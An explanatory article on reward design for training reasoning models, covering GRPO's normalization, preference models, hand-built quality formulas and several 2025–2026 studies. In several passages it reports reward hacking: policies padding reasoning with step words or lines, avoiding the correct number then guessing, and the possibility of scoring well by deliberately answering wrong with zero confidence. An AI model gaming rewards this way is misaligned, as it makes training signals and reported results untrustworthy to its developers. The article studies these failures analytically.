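# Human preference models in place of hand-built reward scores for training reasoning models

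## How reasoning models are rewarded: answer checks, hand-built scores and learned preferences

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering. Developers usually train a general model on text first, then improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make attempts with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and a full attempt, including both the working and the final answer, is called a *completion*.

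For mathematics and much of programming, the reward can come from a fixed program, an *answer checker*, which compares the final answer with a key (or runs the code against tests) and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It scores only the result, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number earns the same reward as a clean one, and a nearly correct attempt earns the same as gibberish. To make finer distinctions, developers sometimes add a graded part to the reward, the *continuous reward channel*. The simplest way to fill it is with *hand-built proxies*, measures that the designer picks to stand in for quality, such as length, fluency or the number of steps. Alternatively, experts can grade solutions, or a *preference model* can learn from people's judgements of which of two completions is better and then score new completions by itself. It is unclear whether human judgement fills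 the channel better than a formula, partly because the most common training algorithm changes graded scores in an odd way before they reach the policy.

### Training on right and wrong answers

The usual name for training against an answer checker is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, though *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to DeepSeek's mathematics work of the same year as well. The Tülu team took the older recipe of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned model of preferences supplies the reward, and put a checking function in that model's place. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then maximises

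$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the completion, and $v$ is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The team chose the value 10 and never tuned it. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the model that training started from. The team had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can verify.

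RLVR is appealing largely because a program that compares numbers is hard to exploit. When the reward comes from a quality formula or a learned model, the policy can learn to produce completions that raise the reward without solving the task any better. This is called *reward hacking*, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* treats both kinds of reward as prone to it. Checkers also make mistakes, rejecting some correct answers and accepting some wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim to correct for these mistakes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

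### The group comparison in GRPO

A reward of 1 means little until the algorithm knows what reward to expect on that problem. The Tülu team used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the second network. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, completion $i$ gets the *advantage*

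$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This advantage applies to every token in the completion. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of four in which one completion is right, so the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 \times 3}/4 \approx 0.433$. The correct completion therefore gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Some software divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 and changes nothing in the argument.)

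If all four completions fail, the rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0). Every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so there is no advantage to assign and the policy learns nothing from the problem on that step. The same happens when all four completions are correct.

This happens often. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $G$ rewards agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of eight gives no signal about two times in three. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that comes with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem over 64 attempts. They found that 59% of the problems would give no signal with groups of four, 44% with groups of eight, and 17%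 with groups of 64. These are estimates from one model's fixed success rates, not measurements from a training run, but drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same numbers (43% for groups of eight). About 11% of the problems give no signal at any group size, because Llama solved them in all 64 attempts or in none.

Hard problems are affected most, and in real training they produce fewer usable updates than easy ones. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, with groups of eight, the hardest class of prompts yielded a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

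### What a graded score adds, and what the division does to it

A graded score breaks these ties. Among four failed attempts, one may have set up the right equation and slipped only in the last line, and ranking it above the others gives the policy something to learn from. Among four correct attempts, the score can favour one that a reader could follow. A bad score can at worst teach poor style when every attempt is correct, at least initially, but it is the only thing determining which failure the policy learns to imitate when every attempt is wrong.

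Suppose four failed completions score 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first completion and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages, so a difference of 0.2 on a quality scale has the same effect on the policy as the difference between a solved problem and an unsolved one. Replacing 0.3 with 0.101 would not change this. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages, and the squared advantages add up to $G$ in any group whose rewards are not all equal.

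A designer might hope to avoid this by giving the graded score a small weight. That works only in groups where the checker has already separated the completions. Let the graded marks be 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 and the weight 0.1, and add the weighted marks to the checker's result:

| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| First completion correct | 1.02, 0.09, 0.04, 0.05 | 1.73, −0.50, −0.62, −0.60 |
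| None correct | 0.02, 0.09, 0.04, 0.05 | −1.18, 1.57, −0.39, 0.00 |

In the group with a correct answer, the graded marks barely affect the advantages. In the group without one, the second completion gets an advantage of 1.57, close to what a sole correct answer gets. Cutting the weight to 0.01 would not change that figure.

Wang's (2026) preprint, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails, provided that the graded score accounts for most of the spread in the rewards. To test it, Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text game and added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the policies all ended with task success of 1% or less, while predictions in the collapsed runs generally became almost perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation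 restored success to the level reached without the extra reward, but no higher. This is one researcher's study of agents, not of mathematics, and its software computed the standard deviation over as many as 200 steps at a time, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four does. The algebra also applies to mathematics, but the collapse may not be as severe there.

Right-or-wrong rewards are largely safe from the problem because their standard deviation is either zero or well above it. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero value is about 0.33 (one success or one failure) and the largest is 0.5, so dividing by it can scale up one group's rewards at most 1.51 times as much as another's. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this bound and contrasts it with a fractional reward from a recommendation task, the share of respondents who had named an item. With that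 reward, a hit on an item named by one respondent in 40 could get the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, but a run on another model with an added control on length trained normally, so the paper presents the fortyfold difference in scaling as a worst case.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores is especially likely to cause problems with learned scores, because they are often close together. When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to similar outputs, the division turns the small differences into full-sized advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls this "illusory advantage". In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the division out of their training because they think it amplifies noise in graded rewards.

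Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this enlargement. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed removing it for another reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The resulting variant is called Dr. GRPO. With it, rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0) give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, while (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives 0.15 and −0.05, so a small weight again has a small effect.

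Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives less weight to questions on which a few completions succeed and most fail, which may be the most instructive ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 problems and a single adjustable parameter for each, ordinary GRPO raised the mean success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88. The rewards in that simulation were all 0 or 1. With graded scores, the division also amplifies small differences, which helps only if those differences reflect the quality of the answers, and that depends on how the scores were produced.

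### Scores learned from comparisons

People find it hard to put a consistent number on the quality of a solution. One rater's 7 is another's 5. Choosing the better of two is easier, so developers mostly collect comparisons and infer the scores. The standard tool for the inference is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every completion $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

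$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a lead of 1 it is 73%, and with a lead of 2 it is 88%.

In a preference model, the score is the output of a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produces one number. Training shows it pairs in which a judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimises the average of

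$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the preferred completion 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below, in which case the correction to the parameters is also larger. The method treats every label as correct, so a wrong one pushes the two scores in the wrong direction.

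The formula uses only the differences between the scores of completions for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another would leave each predicted probability, and so the loss, unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. They cannot show whether a solution is good in absolute terms, or whether the best answer to one question is better than the best answer to another.

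For GRPO this does no harm. Write $c(x)$ for the unknown constant. Every reward in the group contains it, the group mean contains it too, and the subtraction removes it:

$$\big(r_i + c(x)\big) - \big(\mathrm{mean}(r) + c(x)\big) = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$$

*DeepSeekMath* makes the same observation in words, noting that GRPO only compares completions for the same question, which suits reward models because they usually learn from such comparisons. The constant matters again if a designer clips the score, squeezes it into a fixed range or compares it with a threshold before GRPO uses it, because the result then depends on where the scores for that prompt lie.

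Dividing by the standard deviation, however, removes information the comparisons did provide about how strong each preference is. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores determines the share of judges expected to prefer one completion to the other. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, about 55% of judges would prefer the first completion, which is close to indifference. With a gap of 3, about 95% would. After the division, groups with scores (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (3.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give the policy identical advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two completions, only the sign of the difference remains. Standard GRPO therefore trains as hard on a weak preference as on a strong one, even when the preference model has accurately learned that people hardly care which solution they get.

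### Who or what supplied the labels

A *reward model* is any trained model that scores completions. Preference models are one kind, and you can't tell from the training loss who made the judgements. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts the field into human feedback, feedback from AI systems, and rule-based checks. For a question about human judgement, it helps to split human feedback in two, which makes four kinds of label.

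The original kind of learned preference comes from ordinary raters, who have no special training in the subject and pick one of two completions after reading both. Companies have used such labels mainly to make assistants helpful and harmless. Pan and colleagues consider RLHF poorly suited to reasoning because reasoning needs consistent multi-step inference, a stricter standard than coherent text. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, since a rater who cannot follow two proofs can still prefer the one that looks tidier.

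Experts' judgements can contain information about the reasoning that is missing from an answer key or from a lay reader's judgement in the same format. A mathematician can point out that the third line of a proof does not follow from the second, and a physician can point out that an answer leaves out the one test that matters. Experts are scarce and expensive, so few projects have many of these labels.

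A cheap substitute for human judgments is to have another language model judge. Pan and colleagues note that such judges are known to favor their own output and to be sensitive to the order in which they see the candidates. Their labels are often called preference data, so readers have to look up where the labels came from. The Tülu team, for instance, tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with six different values of the penalty $\beta$. The checker alone did better, and the team advised against using the reward model's scores, which they wrote seemed "to introduce more noise". But they had trained that reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the completions. The result is a reason to be cautious about adding a general-purpose score to a working checker, but it is weak evidence about human preferences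 and no evidence about those of experts.

The last kind is trained on a checker's marks rather than anyone's opinion. The developer samples many completions for problems with known answers, marks them with the checker, and trains a network to predict the mark. If $c$ is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the completion is correct, the usual loss is $-[c \log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)]$. Because $q$ can be anything between 0 and 1, it can break ties among failures by favouring those that look more like successes. It also has an absolute meaning, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. But the network learns only from which completions end in the right answer, so if it favours clear writing, that is because clear writing was correlated with right answers in its training data.

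Many reward models for mathematics are trained on whether answers are correct rather than on human preferences, including the one in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model to score 64 completions per question instead of feeding the checker's marks straight into the algorithm. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper attributes part of GRPO's success to the graded score, because GRPO beat a simpler method that reinforced every correct completion equally. However, the simpler method also never penalised wrong answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. The paper describes the reward model's labels in a single sentence, which says that the training data was based on the correctness rule. People wrote the problems and the answer key but did not judge which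 of two solutions was better.

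## A hand-built continuous reward tested on school arithmetic

A hand-built score needs no labels. The designer writes a formula, and the training software applies it to every completion with little computation. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) compared such a formula with a plain right-or-wrong reward on GSM8K, and the formula did worse. For future work, Sahoo suggests "integrating expert judgments or preference modeling into the continuous reward channel" to make training less dependent on noisy handcrafted measures. The experiment is small and has several problems, but the paper includes almost every constant used, which makes it possible to work out where the formula goes wrong and whether a preference model would fix it.

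### What the formula pays for

Sahoo's *hard reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise. A completion that puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags earns another 0.2, but the total cannot exceed 1, so this formatting bonus makes a difference only when the answer is wrong.

The continuous reward is a weighted sum of four components, with the weights taken from the configuration in the appendix:

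$$R_{\text{cont}} = 0.4\,C + 0.25\,P + 0.2\,Q + 0.15\,K$$

$C$ measures how close the answer is to the truth. If $\hat{y}$ is the policy's answer and $y^*$ the true one, let $\epsilon = |\hat{y} - y^*| / \max(|y^*|, 1)$ be the relative error and $d = \big|\log_{10}|\hat{y}| - \log_{10}|y^*|\big|$ the distance in powers of ten. Then

$$C = 0.6\,e^{-\epsilon} + 0.25\,\frac{1}{1+d} + 0.15 \cdot \mathbf{1}[d < 1]$$

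where the last term is a bonus for being within a factor of ten. For a true answer of 72, some possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | $e^{-\epsilon}$ | $1/(1+d)$ | Within a factor of ten | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| 70 | 0.973 | 0.988 | yes | 0.98 |
| 36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | yes | 0.71 |
| 144 | 0.37 | 0.77 | yes | 0.56 |
| 720 | 0.00 | 0.50 | no | 0.13 |

For an answer of 70, all three parts of the reward are above 0.97, so any other weights that add up to one would also give it at least 0.97. A score that high would make sense for a physical measurement, but on a school arithmetic problem 70 is wrong, and its distance from the correct answer, 72, is a poor guide to the reasoning. A model may get 70 by making a slip in the final addition, or by misreading the question and getting close by luck.

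$P$ rewards low *perplexity*, which means that a language model can predict the text's tokens well. $Q$, the reasoning quality, combines the length of the reasoning (ideally 100 words), the number of step words such as "first" and "second" (three are enough) and the number of mathematical symbols (five are enough). $K$ rewards consistency between the reasoning and the final answer.

In this sum, a right answer scores only slightly more than a nearly right one. Correcting 70 to 72 raises the total by 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.008, while step words can add up to 0.06. If a completion that answers 70 has three step words in its reasoning and a correct one has none, the wrong completion scores about 0.05 higher, all else being equal. In a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives this small lead the same weight as a large one, so the policy learns to write more like the wrong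 completion.

This calculation gives both completions full marks for consistency because Sahoo describes the check as comparing the last number in the reasoning with the number in the answer tag. A completion that reasons to 70 and then answers 70 therefore passes, whether or not 70 is correct. The printed formula instead compares the answer with the answer key. Under that formula, the correct completion starts 0.08 ahead, and the wrong one would need both a better length and more step words to overtake it.

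Sahoo also tried two hybrids, in which the weight moves from one reward to the other during training:

$$R_{\text{hybrid}}(t) = w(t)\,R_{\text{hard}} + \big(1 - w(t)\big)\,R_{\text{cont}}, \qquad w(t) = \frac{t - 50}{100} \ \text{ for } 50 \le t < 150$$

Here $t$ is the training step. In the continuous-to-hard version, $w$ is 0 before step 50 and 1 from step 150 on, and the other version does the reverse. In the example, the hard reward gives the right completion 1 and the wrong one 0.2, so a weight of about 6% on the hard reward is enough to correct the ranking. The continuous-to-hard schedule reaches that weight by step 57.

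### Four runs of 200 steps

Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, for 200 steps on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with four completions per prompt. The training used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Sahoo ran the training once for each reward, using the same random seed, and tested each trained model on 100 problems kept out of training.

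| Reward | Test accuracy | Final perplexity | "Stability" | Average reward | Step of best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 2.18 | 0.862 | 0.287 | 5 |
| Continuous | 28% | 2.28 | 0.911 | 0.589 | 4 |
| Continuous to hard | 33% | 2.25 | 0.755 | 0.588 | 4 |
| Hard to continuous | 33% | 2.19 | 0.904 | 0.589 | 4 |

With only 100 test problems, the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards is uncertain. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60/100 + 0.28 \times 0.72/100}$, or about 6.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 25 points. Both policies were tested on the same problems, so a paired comparison might narrow the interval, but that requires results for each problem and the paper gives only totals. The hybrids are 7 points from one pure reward and 5 from the other, which is well within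 the noise. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one seed.

The appendix lists significance tests with p-values of 0.0000, but these evidently compare the rewards themselves and can't be tests of accuracy on 100 problems. Comparing the hard reward with the continuous one, Sahoo gives $t = -28.63$ and an effect size of $-0.809$. By the formulas printed alongside, these figures imply about 2,500 values in each group, and the negative sign means that the hard reward had the lower average. That is expected, because a formula that gives 0.98 for a near miss will give higher rewards on average than an answer checker.

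Sahoo defines stability as $1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(R))$, where $R$ is the reward. A high value means only that the rewards vary little. A policy that fails every problem in the same way would score a perfect 1, even though GRPO could not improve it. Halving the hard reward would raise its stability from 0.862 to about 0.96 without changing any of the advantages. The reported stability of 0.755 corresponds to a variance of 0.32, but the hybrid reward is clipped to between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. Sahoo refers to the variance of "accumulated rewards" and may have added several rewards together before computing it.

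Even on this definition, the table does not support the paper's main claim. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* claims in its abstract, which the NeurIPS website repeats, that hybrids converge faster and are more stable than either pure reward. But the continuous reward was the most stable of the four, and one of the hybrids was the least stable. Both hybrids and the continuous reward reached their best accuracy at step 4, just one step before the hard reward did.

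It is also unclear which experiment the table describes. The configuration in the appendix has two completions per prompt and shifts between the rewards from step 3 to step 7, while the main text gives four completions and a shift from step 50 to step 150. If the appendix configuration is the one that ran, the continuous-to-hard hybrid used the hard reward for more than 190 of its 200 steps. That would make it nearly a repeat of the hard run, and the 7-point difference between them would roughly indicate how much results vary by chance. Under either schedule, it is hard to see why both hybrids earned the same average reward as the purely continuous run.

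The paper gives no test score for the model before training, so readers can't tell whether any of the four rewards improved it. Accuracy on training problems began at 62.5% in every run and ended at 25% in the hard run, 37.5% in both hybrid runs and 62.5% in the continuous run. These figures are all multiples of one eighth, so each probably comes from a handful of completions. The test also stopped each completion after 200 tokens. A policy that had learned to write about 100 words of reasoning with many symbols could reach that limit before giving an answer, which would lower the continuous reward's score for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

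Sahoo's explanation is that the policy optimised the easy components, lowering perplexity quickly while correctness barely changed. However, the continuous run ended with the highest perplexity of the four, which is evidence against this explanation. The constants in the formula also make $P$ nearly insensitive to perplexity. At a perplexity of about 2.2 the component is already at 0.97 or more, and doubling the perplexity would lower the total reward by less than 0.01. The component may have looked maximised because it started near its ceiling. Sahoo also observes that a policy can game the step and word counts, for instance by inserting "first" and "second" without any logic behind them. This is plausible, and the formula rewards it, but the paper does not report how often it happened.

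### Which faults a preference model would fix

A preference model trained on experts' comparisons could replace the reasoning-quality component and probably the perplexity component. A mathematician comparing two solutions can see that a stray "second" adds nothing. The closeness component doesn't need a judge to determine that 70 is wrong, because it already uses the answer key. Its problem is that its curve gives wrong answers too much credit.

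The sum would also remain faulty, because as long as a correct answer is worth only 0.008 more than a near miss, a well-written wrong solution can score higher than a plain right one, whoever judged the writing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on the author's own failed runs, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. Once the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts, it recommends a gate on correctness, so that the other components count fully only when the answer is right. HERO, a method with a learned score, instead keeps that score within limits set by the answer checker. Either remedy works with a hand-built or a learned score, so a fair test of Sahoo's proposal would have to hold the mixing rule fixed and change only the source of the score.

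As of October 2026, no one appears to have published that test. The closest study is *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares rewards for the final answer, for the individual steps and for a weighted mix of the two on a model with half a billion parameters. A fixed rule gives each step 1 if its result matches the expected intermediate value to within 0.00001, and the step reward is the share of steps that match. This is much harder to exploit than a count of the word "first", although a valid solution that takes an unexpected route could score lower.

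Sahoo also has doubts about learned scores, noting that reward models may be only 60–70% accurate even on familiar kinds of task and often generalize poorly to reasoning.

### Fifty formulas instead of one

One bad formula doesn't show that all formulas are bad, so it helps that Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) tried fifty in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model, Kimi K2, write short programs that score a completion, in five rounds of ten. They used each program as an extra reward in a 500-step GRPO run that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K with four completions per group. Kimi K2 wrote each new batch after receiving a ranking of all the earlier programs. The five rounds took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

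Every run kept three fixed rewards, two for the format and one for the answer. The answer reward gave 3 points for an exact match, 0.9 for an answer within 10% of the truth and −1.5 for an answer that was far off. An answer of 70 when the truth is 72 therefore gets partial credit from this reward too, but 2.1 points less than the right answer.

With only the fixed rewards, the policy solved 43.8% of the 1,319 test problems. Adding the best of the fifty programs raised this to 64.9%. That program counts the non-empty lines in the reasoning and gives a reward of 3 for three or more, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none, regardless of what the lines contain. Sahoo warned about this kind of measure.

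Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the policy had learned to pad its reasoning. It wrote 6.1 lines on average, about twice the three needed for the maximum line-count reward. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Crude padding would probably not produce this pattern, though the authors accept that the check could miss subtler tricks. The low cap on the line-count reward probably explains the apparent lack of padding. The reward can teach the policy to write out its working, but once every completion in a group has at least three lines, they all earn the same 3 points, and the remaining differences in reward come mostly from the answer.

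A closely related program gave 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and deducted 1 otherwise, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. The authors explain that harder problems need more than 400 characters of working, so the policy learned to stop early. Another program deducted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The policy learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess, and accuracy fell to 5.5%. A third gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and accuracy ended at 3.0%. The authors blame all three failures on strong penalties that didn't depend on correctness, but they also say the third program required a correct answer for its bonus. Requiring a correct answer evidently isn't enough if the policy can't yet solve the problems in the style that earns the bonus.

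Several things make the 21-point gain look larger than it probably is. The team ranked the programs on the same test problems that it used for the final scores, so the winner's figure includes some luck. Some of the gain may also be a matter of format, because the test counted a right answer outside the proper tags as wrong. When the team relaxed this rule for a combination of the top three programs, its accuracy jumped from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the larger combinations. The paper gives no such figure for the run with only the fixed rewards. The starting point was low as well: an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 63.4% with no training by the team at all. (That is also far above Sahoo's best run, although Sahoo started from the base version of the model and used a different prompt.)

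Still, the gain is too big to dismiss. The team retrained its best combination, which added five programs to the fixed rewards, with three different seeds and got 64.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. So even a crude hand-built measure can help, but a designer can't easily tell a good one from a bad one in advance. Only about six of the fifty programs took accuracy above 60%, and in the first round the average program did slightly worse than the fixed rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues could find the good ones because GSM8K has an answer key to rank them by. Their method doesn't work without a key. Even on GSM8K it selects for right answers, so it can't find a measure of how clear or sound a solution is unless those qualities also produce more right answers.

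### A graded score with a guarantee

Hand design can also start from a theorem instead of a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the policy to state, along with each answer, its confidence $q$ that the answer is right, as a number between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s to judge predictions of rain. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the policy states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the best confidence to state is $p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$,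 which rises with $p$, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Unlike Sahoo's sum, this reward never gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. A right answer earns between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, whatever the stated confidence. This guarantee depends on the penalty used. The logarithmic score, another standard way of judging forecasts, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If it were added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5 + \log 0.5$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn more, at 0. Damani and colleagues point out that a reward for calibration alone has the same weakness, since a policy can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence.

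They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. On three sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 72.7% with the combined reward and 72.9% with the plain right-or-wrong reward. The calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1% and the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, however, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary policy's answers were right also had a calibration error of 0.10, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward's main advantage there is that it needs one model instead of two.

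This hand-designed graded reward does what its designers wanted with almost no loss of accuracy. It also gives GRPO a learning signal when every completion in a group fails, because less confident failures earn more. But it grades how well the policy's confidence matches its correctness. If one correct proof is elegant and another is barely readable, the one given with higher confidence earns more.

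### The probability of the reference answer

Sahoo's perplexity component asked how predictable the policy's own text was, so a fluent wrong solution could do well. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, applied nearly the same quantity to a different text. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, and the software then computes how probable the policy finds the reference answer $a^*$ after that reasoning:

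$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The reward is high when the reasoning makes the right answer easy to predict. It requires only a reference answer, not an answer checker or a judge, and the policy doesn't have to produce an answer. It also distinguishes between failures that a checker would score the same. If one line of reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%, both will usually fail, but their rewards differ by $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, the same as the difference between 20% and 100%. Without the logarithm, these differences would be 0.04 and 0.8.

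The team trained two models with about three billion parameters each on two sets of short-answer mathematics problems, MATH and the larger DeepScaleR. Their algorithm compares each completion with the average of the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured accuracy in two ways, taking the most probable token each time ("greedy") and drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities ("sampled"). The figures are averages over two seeds, in percent:

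| Model and problems | Greedy, right-or-wrong reward | Greedy, log-probability reward | Sampled, right-or-wrong reward | Sampled, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

With greedy answers, models trained with the new reward do about as well as those trained with the checker, and clearly better in one of four cases. With sampled answers, they do 7 to 13 points worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that training on log-probabilities heavily penalizes a policy for ruling out the right answer, so the policy keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling then picks wrong ones more often. Whether this gap matters depends on how people will generate answers from the model.

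For short answers, a simple formula can replace the checker. The larger aim was to use it for long answers, such as proofs, that no program can mark. The team tried this on about 50,000 theorem-and-proof items and a similar number of general instructions. On the proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including the formatting, and the Qwen model's from 226 to about 5. With so little reasoning left, training was effectively ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference text directly, and the final scores were almost exactly the same as with that method.

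At the start of training, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower probability for the reference answer, so the reward pushed the policy toward shorter reasoning. The length later recovered on short-answer problems but not on proofs. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Earlier work by Tang and colleagues, with a variant of this reward and roughly ten times as much training, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

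Even then, this reward would be an awkward measure of a proof's quality. It depends on how well the policy can predict the exact wording of one reference proof, so reasoning that leads to a different valid proof may earn less than reasoning that merely echoes the reference.

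## Preference models where no answer key exists: DeepSeek-R1 and RLMT

Developers need an answer key to find out which reward formula works, and a request for a meal plan or a cover letter has none. For such requests, they train reasoning models on learned preference scores. DeepSeek used these scores for a small part of R1's training, but not for mathematics or code. A team at Princeton used them as the entire reward.

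### Rules for mathematics and code

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained with only rule-based rewards. GRPO sampled 16 completions for each question, an answer checker gave each correct one a reward of 1, and a second rule rewarded completions that put their reasoning in the required tags. Training lasted 10,400 steps of 512 completions each, or about 5.3 million completions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

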